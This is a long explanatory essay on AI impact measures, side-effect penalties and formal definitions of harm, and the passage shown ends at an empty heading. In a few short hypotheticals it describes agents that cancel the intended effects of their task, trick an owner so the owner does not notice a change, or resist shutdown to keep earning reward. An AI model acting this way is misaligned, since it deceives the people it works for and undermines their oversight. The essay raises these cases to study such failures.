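In 2018 Alex Turner, who later led the work on attainable utility preservation, listed the properties an impact measure should have before anyone relies on it to restrain a very powerful agent. It should work with any task and environment, and it should give roughly the same score to the same actions however the agent represents the world. It should penalise large and irreversible effects more than small and reversible ones, and give no incentive for offsetting. Before designers switch the agent on, they should also know the maximum impact the measure allows.

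He also wanted the measure to be value-agnostic. That requirement allows a count of how many of the originally reachable states an agent can still reach, but rules out a neural network that compares two states and outputs the amount of "bad change" between them.

Turner argued against basing an impact measure on learned values, partly because designers want the measure in case the agent has learned the wrong values. If the measure depends on those values too, the same mistake can corrupt both the agent's goals and the measure. Suppose an agent has wrongly concluded that its principal doesn't mind losing her old letters. A penalty that relies on this conclusion won't stop the agent from throwing them away, but a penalty on irreversible change might.

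He also argued that a robust value-sensitive measure would already solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what people want. Suppose B(s) reliably measures how much worse state s is than the baseline, and is negative when s is better. A designer who had B would not need a task reward or λ, because she could tell the agent to maximise −B(s) and it would look for whatever people consider best. Building B is therefore at least as hard as solving alignment, which the impact measure was meant to avoid.

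This argument applies to a measure that is right about everything. A measure that merely gives furniture more weight than air currents also depends on human values, but nobody could maximise its negation and expect a good world. Turner accepted that a measure could rely on a rough picture of human preferences, but objected that every error in the picture would become an error in the measure. By July 2020 he had withdrawn his list as a way of grading impact measures.

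### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. He calls a measure objective if it doesn't depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophe, and useful if the agent can still do worthwhile things.

It is easy to design a penalty that is objective and safe. Suppose the task reward can never exceed 1, and the penalty is 0 for doing nothing and 2 for doing anything else. The agent will then never act. Shah pointed out that this penalty meets nearly every requirement on Turner's list, except that a measure should express a natural and clearly defined idea.

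To show why a useful measure of side effects seems to require human values, he imagined people who placed a very high value on human superiority at games. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading human Go players, would have been a catastrophe for them. An objective measure has to give AlphaGo the same score in their world as in ours, so a rule based on that score would either allow it in their world, where it is catastrophic, or forbid it in ours, where it is harmless.

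Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, for instance by switching it off. This would ruin only the goal of never losing a game, and he thought human goals are not like that. In his view, real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, which an objective measure can detect. He had yet to see anyone describe a terrible outcome with a low objective impact.

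This is a good reply for disasters like human extinction. But it relies on a claim about what human goals are like, which is itself information about human values, and the claim may have exceptions. In the same discussion, Wei Dai suggested a possible exception, the goal of never causing extreme suffering. An agent might cause such suffering without changing much else in the physical world, and no later action could undo the failure. Shah said that he had not proved his claim, and that he wanted anyone who proposed an impact measure to explain why the claim did not apply to it.

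### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a smaller-scale example. A robot can reach its destination by wading through a shallow pool. A bucket in front of the pool holds water with a slightly different balance of salts than the pool, and on the fastest route the robot kicks the bucket into the pool.

If a robot spills a bucket of water into a pool, whether it can reverse this depends on what people care about. If the water is ordinary, they may care only about the rough quantity, and the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If somebody balanced the salts for an industrial process, restoring that balance takes a lot of difficult work. If the water came from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died, that person may care about the exact molecules, which nobody can restore.

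Nearly every action is irreversible in some respect, and some conceivable utility function counts that change as a huge loss. A robot that avoided all such actions to be safe would do nothing. To be useful, the robot must be able to kick over the bucket when nobody cares about the water and there is something to gain.

Other researchers tried to distinguish the buckets by physical facts alone. Michael Cohen, commenting on Armstrong's example, suggested that attainable utility would give more protection to a salt mixture that is hard to recreate, because losing it would set back more goals. Donald Hobson imagined that the wrong salts would later make a nuclear reactor explode, which would reveal that the bucket matters. Both suggestions work for the industrial bucket, but neither protects the bathwater, which is easy to replace for every purpose except the one that matters to the widow. Armstrong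 replied that what people accept as "the same" varies too much for a physical definition; if they just need some kind of liquid, for example, even purple-tinted alcohol will do.

Turner objected to the whole framing. He said attainable utility preservation is meant to stop the agent from taking away people's power, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want, not to work out what it means for people to be minimally affected. By that standard, an agent that spills the bathwater but leaves people in charge passes, even though it has caused a negative side effect.

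In the same discussion, Krakovna said that designers must choose whether to use human preferences to pick the auxiliary rewards. If they do, the measure can protect the bathwater, but it is no longer value-agnostic. If they don't, nothing guarantees that the precious bucket will get a higher penalty than the ordinary one.

### Two jars and two people

To test this argument in a simpler case, suppose a robot earns a task reward of 1 for crossing a hall, and it can pass on the left or the right in the same number of steps. A jar blocks each side, and the robot breaks the jar on the side it takes. Ana would find the loss of the left jar catastrophic and wouldn't miss the right one. Ben feels the opposite way.

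With relative reachability and γᵣ = 1, breaking either jar makes half of all states unreachable, so both routes have a deviation of ½. If the penalty applies once and we ignore discounting, crossing is worth 1 − ½λ. When λ is below 2, the robot crosses but has no reason to prefer either side, so it may break Ana's jar when it works for Ana. When λ is above 2, it stays where it is, which keeps both jars safe but helps neither person.

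Another value-agnostic measure might give the jars different scores, perhaps because one is heavier. But it would give the same two scores whether the robot worked for Ana or for Ben, so a ranking that was right for one of them would be wrong for the other. Hence no measure without information about the principal can rank these two routes correctly for both people. A measure could use physical facts that reveal Ana's attachment, such as the state of her brain or how often she dusts the jar, but it would then be using information about what she values.

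The proof works only if the robot has no harmless route. If we add a detour that breaks nothing, the robot will go around both jars for a suitable λ, whoever it works for. The robot also doesn't need a complete theory of human values in this example, since it only has to know which jar matters. A broken jar is a catastrophe only for its owner, so the example does not meet Turner's challenge to describe a terrible outcome for humanity with a low objective impact.

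### Why not simply learn the values?

If an impact measure needs information about values anyway, designers could drop the measure and have the agent learn values directly. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that a separate impact term might still be useful because it makes the reward function easier to interpret, though she was not very certain of this. For example, a designer who inspected the term might notice that it gives no weight to the neighbours' fences, which would be easy to miss in a single learned score for everything.

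The measure may also need much less information than an agent that must learn values in general. Krakovna and Armstrong agreed that it needs some human preferences but not all. *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* illustrates this with the advice not to smash vases needlessly but to ignore convection currents. The paper points out that people of all political, moral and cultural persuasions could agree on that. They would be less likely to agree on whether buying veal counts as damage.

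Evan Hubinger is more sceptical in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*. He thinks a measure that really corrected a faulty objective would have to capture basically everything people might care about, and he doesn't see what it would then add. This objection is weaker if the measure only has to prevent the worst mistakes.

Hubinger uses the mathematics of attainable utility for a different purpose, which is to measure whether an optimisation method is value-neutral, meaning that it helps many different goals about equally. He replaces the average change across goals with the standard deviation, which measures the spread. Suppose one method raises the attainable value of three goals by 2 each, while another raises them by 6, 0 and 0. The average gain is 2 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first method and about 2.8 for the second. He worries about AI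 systems that are better at pursuing goals that are easy to specify, because those goals would then win out over the rest of what people want.

Even value-neutrality requires choices about values, because someone has to select the goals and put them in comparable units. One commenter noted that almost any method would look biased if the goals included making both paperclips and perpetual motion machines, because no method can produce the machines.

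### How the agent represents the world

Designers can put information about values into an impact measure by choosing how to represent states, how to weight different options, which baseline to use, and whose options to preserve.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Krakovna about a butterfly whose flapping changes the weather all over the earth a year later. That probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city should. In one of the test cases that Filan has collected, an agent has to cool a data centre, which it can do normally or, more efficiently, by starting an ice age. Either way, almost every air molecule ends up in a different place, so a measure that compares molecules can't distinguish the two methods. A measure that compares average temperatures across regions can, but we would choose those averages because people care about the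 climate and not about where each molecule is.

Arbital's *Low impact* likewise discusses dividing the universe into variables that the agent should mostly leave alone. According to *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*, someone must then decide which descriptions of the world are important and what counts as a small change to them.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, doubt that coarser variables are enough. In a chaotic environment, small actions eventually change coarse variables too, such as the weather. A high λ then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low λ may let it cause real damage, because the penalty can't distinguish damage from ordinary chaotic change. The problem worsens as the agent gets better at predicting the consequences of its actions. An advanced agent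 might also benefit from changing its own representation, and the designer would then lose control over how coarse that representation is.

Lindner and colleagues suggested comparing probabilities of outcomes, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, so that disturbances from other sources would average out. They knew of no working method that did this.

### How much each option counts

Krakovna distinguished two ways to adjust the penalty in the bucket example. If the robot has to cross the pool to put out a fire, the designer can choose a low λ so that the robot will kick the bucket if necessary. But the designer cannot use λ to make the robot spare one bucket rather than another. That requires giving some states or auxiliary rewards more weight than others. Equal weights are also a choice, and in the hall they amount to assuming that both jars are equally important to Ana.

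Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded in proportion to production and penalized for the mass of waste, measured against a plant that is not running. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reactions both earn a task reward of 10 an hour, but one releases 10 kg of oxygen and the other 2 kg of poison. With a penalty of λ per kilogram, the rewards are 10 − 10λ and 10 − 2λ, so the agent chooses the poison for any λ between 0 and 5. Above 5, it shuts down the plant. No value of λ makes it choose the oxygen, but separate penalties of 0 per kilogram of oxygen and 1 per kilogram of poison would.

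A penalty on all change also discourages good side effects. If an agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it should do so, but the penalty would give it a reason not to. With attainable utility, designers can distinguish good side effects from bad ones through the value functions they choose. According to Lindner and colleagues, how to choose these functions well is still an open problem.

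Even with sensible weights, λ can be hard to set. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves as they want. But the range of useful values may be so narrow that lowering λ by a fixed step skips it, turning an agent that does nothing into one that is unsafe.

### Which baseline to choose

Whether a baseline is sensible depends on what people expect from the agent. The stepwise inaction baseline fails for an agent that is driving. Lindner and colleagues note that measuring from the beginning of the task may not help either, because the agent may have taken over a moving car from a human. Experts could write a safe default policy for a particular task, but this takes time and isn't always feasible. Inaction is also a poor assumption for predicting delayed effects. If an agent jumps, predicting that it then does nothing leaves out its plan for landing.

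Choosing a baseline is harder still when large downstream effects are the purpose of the task. Filan's examples on AXRP are a cure for cancer and the invention of the internet. Cured patients live longer and do things they would not otherwise have done, so the world moves further from one in which the agent did nothing. The ordinary inaction baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to cancel these effects while technically completing its task. Turner discussed an extreme version, a cure that also kills the patient when the cancer would have. In another of Filan's test cases, an agent paints a car pink and could then trick the owner into not noticing, to keep the owner from telling everyone about it online.

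But sometimes we want the agent to offset its effects. If it builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, it should clean that up. Krakovna had proposed that the task reward should protect the intended results. Filan asked whether anyone could specify all the good consequences of a cure or the internet, and Krakovna wasn't sure. She thought designers might reset the baseline when the agent completes its task, but said this felt "a bit hacky".

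Lindner and colleagues raise further problems with her proposal. Many tasks have no clear end. If a completed task keeps earning reward, the agent has a reason to resist shutdown. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore damage the completed task causes.

They suggest using a causal graph, a diagram that shows which events cause which. The agent would leave in place whatever its completed task causes, and could offset its other effects. This works for the open door, since being at the shop doesn't cause the door to be open. It works less well for the power plant, because a running plant causes both electricity and pollution. To keep the electricity and clean up the pollution, the agent has to know which one people wanted.

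### Whose options to preserve

Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task method all measure what the agent itself could still do. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward the agent for what others will be able to achieve after it has finished. When it reaches a final state s′, its reward is:

α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own task reward, and each V is a possible value function for somebody who acts later. V(s′) is the total reward that person can expect from s′ onwards, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right function. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the rewards of others, respectively. Before the final state, the agent receives only α₁ · r₁. Without discounting, the simplest future-task method is the special case in which every V is a possible value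 function for the agent itself.

The difference appears when agents have different abilities or needs. The experiments tested this in simulated kitchens, where one agent prepares food and another uses the kitchen afterwards. The table gives the extra steps for the first agent, then for the second.

| Kitchen | Ordinary agent | Agent that imagines itself as the next user | Considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
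| Salad | 0, task impossible | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, task impossible | 1, task impossible | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, task impossible | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad kitchen, closing the fridge takes one extra step and keeps the food from spoiling. In the peanut kitchen, the next user has an allergy, so the room needs disinfecting, which takes two steps. An agent that doesn't have the allergy and imagines itself as the next user only cleans, which takes one step. This agent is also tall, so it puts the salt on a shelf that the next user takes longer to reach. In the last kitchen, both versions of the agent turn on the oven for somebody who wants to bake, a positive side effect that nobody requested.

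In an earlier version of the paper, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) tested two agents that worked at the same time and needed the same key. When α₂ was below 1/90, the first agent left with the key; it received a reward of −24 and the other received −123. Above that value, it returned the key, and the rewards were −25 and −33. The threshold is 1/90 because returning the key lowers the first agent's reward by 1 and raises the other's by 90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the other go first, which lowered its own reward by 8 and raised the other's by 8.

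More caring did not always increase the agents' combined reward. In a version where the agents took turns, a high α₂ made the first agent carry extra materials for the second, which lowered their average reward. Caring about one person can also burden another. In another experiment, the agent cared so much about somebody's garden that it fenced the garden off, and a third agent had to take a longer path.

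This method needs a lot of information about values. In most of the experiments, the agent knew the other agents' value functions with certainty. The researchers suggest that in practice designers might get them from observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but warn that an agent with the wrong value functions may do harm. People's rewards may also have very different scales. If one person's rewards range from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, a simple sum will mostly reflect the second person's rewards unless the designer adjusts the coefficients.

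Even with the right value functions, the designer has to decide how to combine them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show this with six agents who enter a room from different places to play with the same doll. If the first agent maximises the expected reward of all six, it leaves the doll near the majority. If it maximises the reward of whoever does worst, it puts the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest walk. If it is penalised for making anyone worse off than at the start but not rewarded for making them better off, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would be worse for agent 6, even though most of the others would have a shorter walk.

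## What does it mean to harm someone?

The agent that left the doll where it found it was following a rule against making anyone worse off than they were at the start. Most philosophers who write about harm use a different comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In the version given in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event is harmful overall for someone if she is better off in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen.

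Suppose a nursing robot slows a fatal illness. The patient will be worse off next month than he is today, but better off than he would have been without the robot, so on the counterfactual account the robot has benefited him. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson defended a before-and-after comparison in 1990, but Rabenberg notes in *Harm* that she later rejected it. Counterfactual accounts are still dominant, according to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh.

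### Pre-emption and failures to benefit

*A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* lists five serious objections to the account. Two of them shaped the definitions of harm that computer scientists later wrote for machines.

One problem for the counterfactual account of harm is pre-emption. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so the counterfactual account implies that it did not harm him, although it obviously did. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes this example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, who thought the concept of harm was such a mess that philosophers should replace it. By the same reasoning, a program that steals a customer's data would not harm the customer if another program was about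 to steal the same data.

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman defends a version of the counterfactual account that he says solves the preemption problem. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead revises the account to prioritize the alternatives relevant in the situation. Philosophers still disagree about whether any such revision works.

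The other objection concerns failures to benefit. *Harm, Failing to Benefit, and the Counterfactual Comparative Account* (2022) gives the example of Batman not giving Robin a new set of golf clubs. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, but Batman hasn't harmed him. An AI agent would face this problem constantly, because a robot washing the dishes could nearly always be doing something that would benefit somebody more.

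### Bad conditions and setbacks to interests

Some philosophers define harm without comparing how well off the person is in two situations. On Elizabeth Harman's non-comparative account, you harm people if you cause them pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. This gives the right answer about the heart attack and the golf clubs. But suppose somebody steals half of a lottery winner's money. The winner is still rich and in none of these conditions, yet the thief has surely harmed her. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this example against such accounts in *Counterfactual harm*. They also point out that the formal methods for deciding what caused what rely on counterfactuals, so a definition that uses the word "cause" still involves a comparison.

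Seana Shiffrin's account is also non-comparative. As Rabenberg describes it, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will.

In *Harm to Others*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg understood harm as a setback to interests. A person has an interest in something, such as her health, savings or reputation, if she stands to gain or lose depending on how it goes. The theft sets back the lottery winner's interest in her money, however much she has left. Rabenberg counts Feinberg among the defenders of the counterfactual view, so Feinberg's account still relies on the comparison, with interests as the things compared.

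### Comparing with a default action

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. It requires a causal model, which is a set of equations for how actions and circumstances produce outcomes. It also requires a default action ā, with which to compare what the agent did. If the agent took action a in context x and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max( 0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y) )

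The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. P is the probability of that outcome, given what actually happened, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. Only cases where the default would have been better add to the harm. The other cases go into a matching formula for benefit, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default.

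If the default is that Batman keeps his golf clubs, keeping them doesn't harm Robin. If Robin had already paid for the clubs in a shop, the default would be that the shopkeeper hands them over, so keeping them would harm Robin. To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues count only some of the causal paths from an action to its outcome. If one thief robs Bob a moment before another would have, they can measure the harm of the robbery while ignoring that it kept the other thief away.

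### Two drugs with the same survival rate

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A gentle drug cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. A risky drug cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% of patients survive (for the gentle drug, 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). An agent that looks only at survival would be indifferent between the drugs, but they say doctors prefer the gentle one because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

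The harm calculation assumes that patients differ in three independent ways. Half are robust enough to survive untreated, 40% don't respond to the gentle drug, and 20% have a fatal allergy to the risky one. Survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the default action is no treatment.

| Out of 100 patients | No treatment | Gentle drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
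| Die, but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Live, but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0 | 30 | 40 |

The risky drug harms the 10% of patients (0.5 × 0.2) who are both robust and allergic. The gentle drug harms nobody, because the patients who die after taking it are neither robust nor responsive and would have died anyway.

The figure of 10 depends on the traits being independent. If all the allergic patients would have died untreated, the risky drug would harm nobody. If they would all have survived untreated, it would harm 20 in 100. The survival rates would be the same in each case, so we can't learn which is true from a clinical trial that measures only survival, because no patient can both take the drug and go without it.

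### Making an agent averse to harm

Richens and colleagues then subtract the harm from the utility:

V = U − λh

This has the same form as an impact penalty, except that h measures a person's loss instead of a change to the world. The gentle drug is worth 0.8 and the risky drug 0.8 − 0.1λ, so an agent with any λ above 0 chooses the gentle one.

Giving deaths from the risky drug a lower score would achieve the same result here, but Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works everywhere. Under fairly mild conditions, for any objective that depends only on what happens and not on what would have happened, some change in how actions lead to outcomes would make it favour a needlessly harmful action. This is true even if the agent retrains after the change. The proof does not show how likely such a change is.

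In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, add a certain $10 to the return, or cancel the investment. An assistant that penalises variance never adds the $10, whatever the size of the penalty, because it penalises market fluctuations as if it had caused them. If the penalty is high enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm adds the $10, but only if the size of its penalty, λ, is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so penalising harm doesn't guarantee caution.

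The researchers also applied their method to a model of the drug aripiprazole that others had fitted to clinical trial data. According to the model, a dose lower than the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the improvement in symptoms.

But a penalty on harm can also lead to more deaths. Suppose the makers of the risky drug improve it so that it kills only 15% of patients and cures the rest. It now harms 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5% of patients. With λ = 1 its value is 0.85 − 0.075 = 0.775, still below the gentle drug's 0.8. The agent keeps choosing the gentle drug, and five more patients in every hundred die. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) describes this as perhaps the most serious problem for a policy-maker, since counterfactual rules in general lead to more deaths than rules based on average outcomes. A doctor who puts "do no harm"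 first might accept those deaths when a health minister would not.

### Comparing with a default utility

Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default utility d, a level of well-being that people can disagree about and that may depend on the context. On their definition, an act x that leads to outcome o harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- H1: u(o) < d, so the outcome is worse for her than the default.
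- H2: There is an alternative act x′ and a better outcome o′, such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

Strict harm also requires H3, u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have followed from x′.

The outcomes o′ and o″ can differ because of how the definition treats causes. When we imagine the alternative act, we may keep some facts as they actually were. For example, the cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we keep that fact and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. It also harmed him if the default is being alive.

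Under H1, Robin isn't harmed by not getting the golf clubs, because he had no reason to expect any and so doesn't fall below the default. Beckers and colleagues compare this with tipping. A waiter in the United States depends on tips, so a customer who leaves none harms him, but leaving no tip does no harm in a country where waiters don't expect one.

In another of their examples, an autonomous car is about to hit a stationary car and steers into a safety fence instead. Bob, in the driver's seat, suffers a minor injury with a utility of 0.5. A collision would have given him 0, and no injury 1. With d = 1, the car harmed Bob, because he would have been unhurt without the swerve if we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary one. But if the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it didn't strictly harm him, because the collision would have left him worse off. Bob objects that the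 car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both the stationary car and the fence. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, measure the amount of harm as

max( 0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o) )

using whichever alternative makes it largest. For Bob, this gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

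Beckers and colleagues also apply their approach to the two drugs. They agree that the risky drug does more harm, but find that it harms 20% of patients and the gentle drug 16%, compared with 10% and 0% for Richens and colleagues. Out of 100 patients who take the gentle drug, 20 die, and 16 of those would have lived with the risky one, which gives the 16%. With the risky drug, 20 also die, and 16 of those would have lived with the gentle one. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did. Beckers and colleagues presumably count them as harmed because the drug killed them before the disease could, just as the heart attack killed Batman before the cannonball could.

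### Where the definitions disagree

Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues compare each drug only with no treatment, even though the doctor had three options. Richens and colleagues reply that this is the usual way to judge medicines. A drug that works less well than another is less beneficial, but we don't normally call it harmful. Both comparisons seem useful in medicine, for different purposes. A regulator deciding whether a drug is dangerous needs the comparison with no treatment, while the family of a patient who died after getting the wrong drug will want the comparison with the right one.

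In another objection, a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, because the doctor took the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be the proper or expected action. Here the natural comparison is with giving no drug, which shows the harm.

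Definitions of harm that use a default utility also have counterexamples. Suppose a soldier is drowning, his officer decides not to swim out to him, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried to rescue him, that sniper would have held fire, but a second sniper would have shot the soldier. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the second sniper didn't shoot. On that assumption a rescue would have worked, so the definition implies that the officer harmed the soldier by not attempting one. This is hard to accept, because the soldier would have died anyway.

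In another case, Alice steals money from Bob, and a colleague takes pity on him and replaces it. Bob ends up at his default utility, so H1 fails and, under the definition, the theft did him no harm. Raising the default would make the theft count as harm, but the more Alice stole, the higher the default would have to be.

These are good objections, but Richens and colleagues get the right answers partly by choosing which causal paths to count. Beckers and colleagues complain that this gives the modeler too much freedom to obtain the result they want. Beckers and colleagues' own definition is also hard to compute, because it requires searching through alternative acts and combinations of facts to hold fixed. They expect most practical models to be small enough for this search. Richens and colleagues reply that even their simple model of drug doses is too large, since a dose can take any value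 in a range.

### Later work on the definitions

Later papers use ideas from both sides. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) considers a causal definition with a default utility an appealing starting point for safety requirements that engineers can verify. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) adapts the formula of Richens and colleagues to systems that help experts make predictions. Such a system does harm when an expert who would have been right without it is wrong with it, and the user sets a limit on the average amount of this harm. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the share of people who do worse under an action that gives better results on average.

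A recent objection applies when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine patients with latent tuberculosis who can go untreated or take strong or weak antibiotics. The possible outcomes, from worst to best, are death, extensively resistant tuberculosis, less resistant tuberculosis, latent tuberculosis, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them.

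| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 get extensively resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 are well again with side effects |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 get less resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 are well again without side effects |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. An agent that switches whenever a new option helps at least as many people as it harms would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, ending up with a more harmful option than the one it started with.

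This happens because the rule counts how many people do better or worse but ignores by how much. Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing average utilities, which always gives a consistent ranking. That ranking still depends on the utilities, even when two scales put the six outcomes in the same order. On one of their scales, latent tuberculosis scores 5 out of 10, and strong antibiotics rank first and no treatment ranks last. A second scale raises latent tuberculosis to 8 and changes the scores of the two resistant forms, which exactly reverses the ranking.

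### What makes a life go better

Every account of harm leaves open both the point of comparison, such as a default action or a default utility, and the measure of how well someone's life is going, written as U or u in the formulas. Even Harman's account needs a comparison to determine what caused the pain or disease. Supporters of the counterfactual account often see it as an advantage that their account works with any theory of well-being, but De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that this neutrality is an illusion.

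The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Well-Being* divides theories of well-being into three types. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship or knowledge, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

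Suppose a woman has spent ten years recording the number plates of cars that pass her window, and she wants the record to survive her. An agent whose task is to free up space on her computer deletes the file, although it could have deleted something else. She never tries to open the file again and never finds out. The default action is to leave the file alone.

If U measures pleasure, it is the same with or without the file, so the formula gives zero harm. If U measures the satisfaction of desires, the agent has harmed her, because she wanted her record to survive her and it will not. On the standard version of this theory, a desire is satisfied if what the person wants happens, whether or not she knows about it. This leaves open which of her desires should count. If U is an objective list of pleasure, friendship, knowledge and achievement, the formula probably gives zero harm again, because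 a list of number plates isn't much of an achievement. If the file had been a history of her family, the same list might count its loss as a harm.

Whether the agent did harm also depends on the comparison. If the disk was about to fail and destroy the file anyway, the agent did no harm on the simple counterfactual account, even if U measures desires.

### Thwarted wishes and wrongs

The deleted file also shows why we should distinguish harming a person from thwarting a wish. The agent thwarted the woman's wish on any theory, but this is a harm in itself only on a desire theory. Beckers and colleagues suggest that when a parent refuses to give a child ice cream, we might judge whether this harms the child by the parent's view of what is good for the child instead of the child's own. Even a desire theorist can deny that the refusal is harmful overall, if the child has a stronger desire to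 avoid toothache. Conversely, an agent can harm its principal by doing what she asks, such as ordering cigarettes for her.

Being wronged is different from being harmed because it depends on what other people owe you. The agent arguably wronged the woman by deleting her file without permission, even if her life went no worse. A person can also be harmed without being wronged. If an agent helps its principal write an excellent job application, another applicant may miss out on the job and be worse off, but nobody has treated him unfairly. Feinberg thought that, for the purposes of criminal law, a setback to someone's interests counts as harm only if it also wrongs them. An agent that had to avoid every setback to anyone's interests could hardly help its principal compete for anything.

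The principal who believes it is wrong to buy veal is a harder case. If her agent orders veal and she enjoys it without learning what it was, a hedonist would say she was not harmed. A desire theorist would first have to decide whether her conviction counts as a desire and, if so, how much weight to give it against her taste for veal.

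## Which of a person's conflicting values should count?

The principal who likes veal but thinks buying it is wrong gives her agent two standards for judging the same order. Roff sees this difficulty in side effects generally. She thinks an agent can't truly avoid negative side effects unless it knows which of a person's values to prioritize and which to discount. She reaches this conclusion by comparing reinforcement learning with a moral theory.

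### Reinforcement learning as utilitarianism

Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the available one that produces the most utility. In its hedonistic form, utility is pleasure minus pain. Roff thinks a reinforcement-learning agent follows almost the same logic. Utilitarians can't define the good without circularity unless they rely on a non-moral signal, so they use pleasure and pain, while the agent uses its reward. Both choose the act they expect to produce the largest total of their signal in the long run.

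If the comparison holds, the agent probably shares the theory's familiar problems. In Roff's example, someone who thinks their time is worth more than other people's may decide that pushing into a queue maximises utility, but if everybody reasoned this way there would be no queues. Rule utilitarians answer that people should follow the rules that do most good when everyone observes them. But breaking such a rule would sometimes do more good, and a rule utilitarian must then either break it, which means going back to judging single acts, or keep it and be accused of "rule worship".

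Anyone who maximises utility also has to say what it is. Roff lists pleasure, other mental states and the satisfaction of preferences. The preferences might be a person's actual ones, however selfish or irrational, the ones she would have if she were informed, or ones that change with her circumstances. Utilitarians also disagree about whether to count everyone's good impartially or to let a parent give extra weight to her own child. Theories that accept many values instead of one need a further theory of how to rank them when they conflict, and Roff requires the ranking to be consistent and not arbitrary. She says that averaging the values doesn't guarantee the best outcome, though a constraint such as fairness might settle some conflicts.

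The comparison is only partly convincing, because utilitarians care about everyone's welfare, whereas the agent maximises whatever number its designer chose. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) treats rewards from the environment as one form of utility function and describes an important difference between reinforcement learning and ethical AI. Rewards also need not be hedonistic. A designer could, for instance, subtract 1,000 from the reward whenever the agent breaks a promise.

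But the agent would still reason about promises much as a utilitarian does. With γ = 0.9, breaking one promise now lowers the agent's discounted reward by 1,000, while breaking two at the next step lowers it by 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800. If those are its only options, the agent breaks one promise now to avoid breaking two later. Someone who thinks breaking promises is simply forbidden would refuse to break even one. A designer could get the same refusal by removing the action from the agent's options, but then the prohibition would not come from the reward. So Roff seems right about the form of the agent's reasoning, but not about its content.

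### The misanthrope who likes pinching

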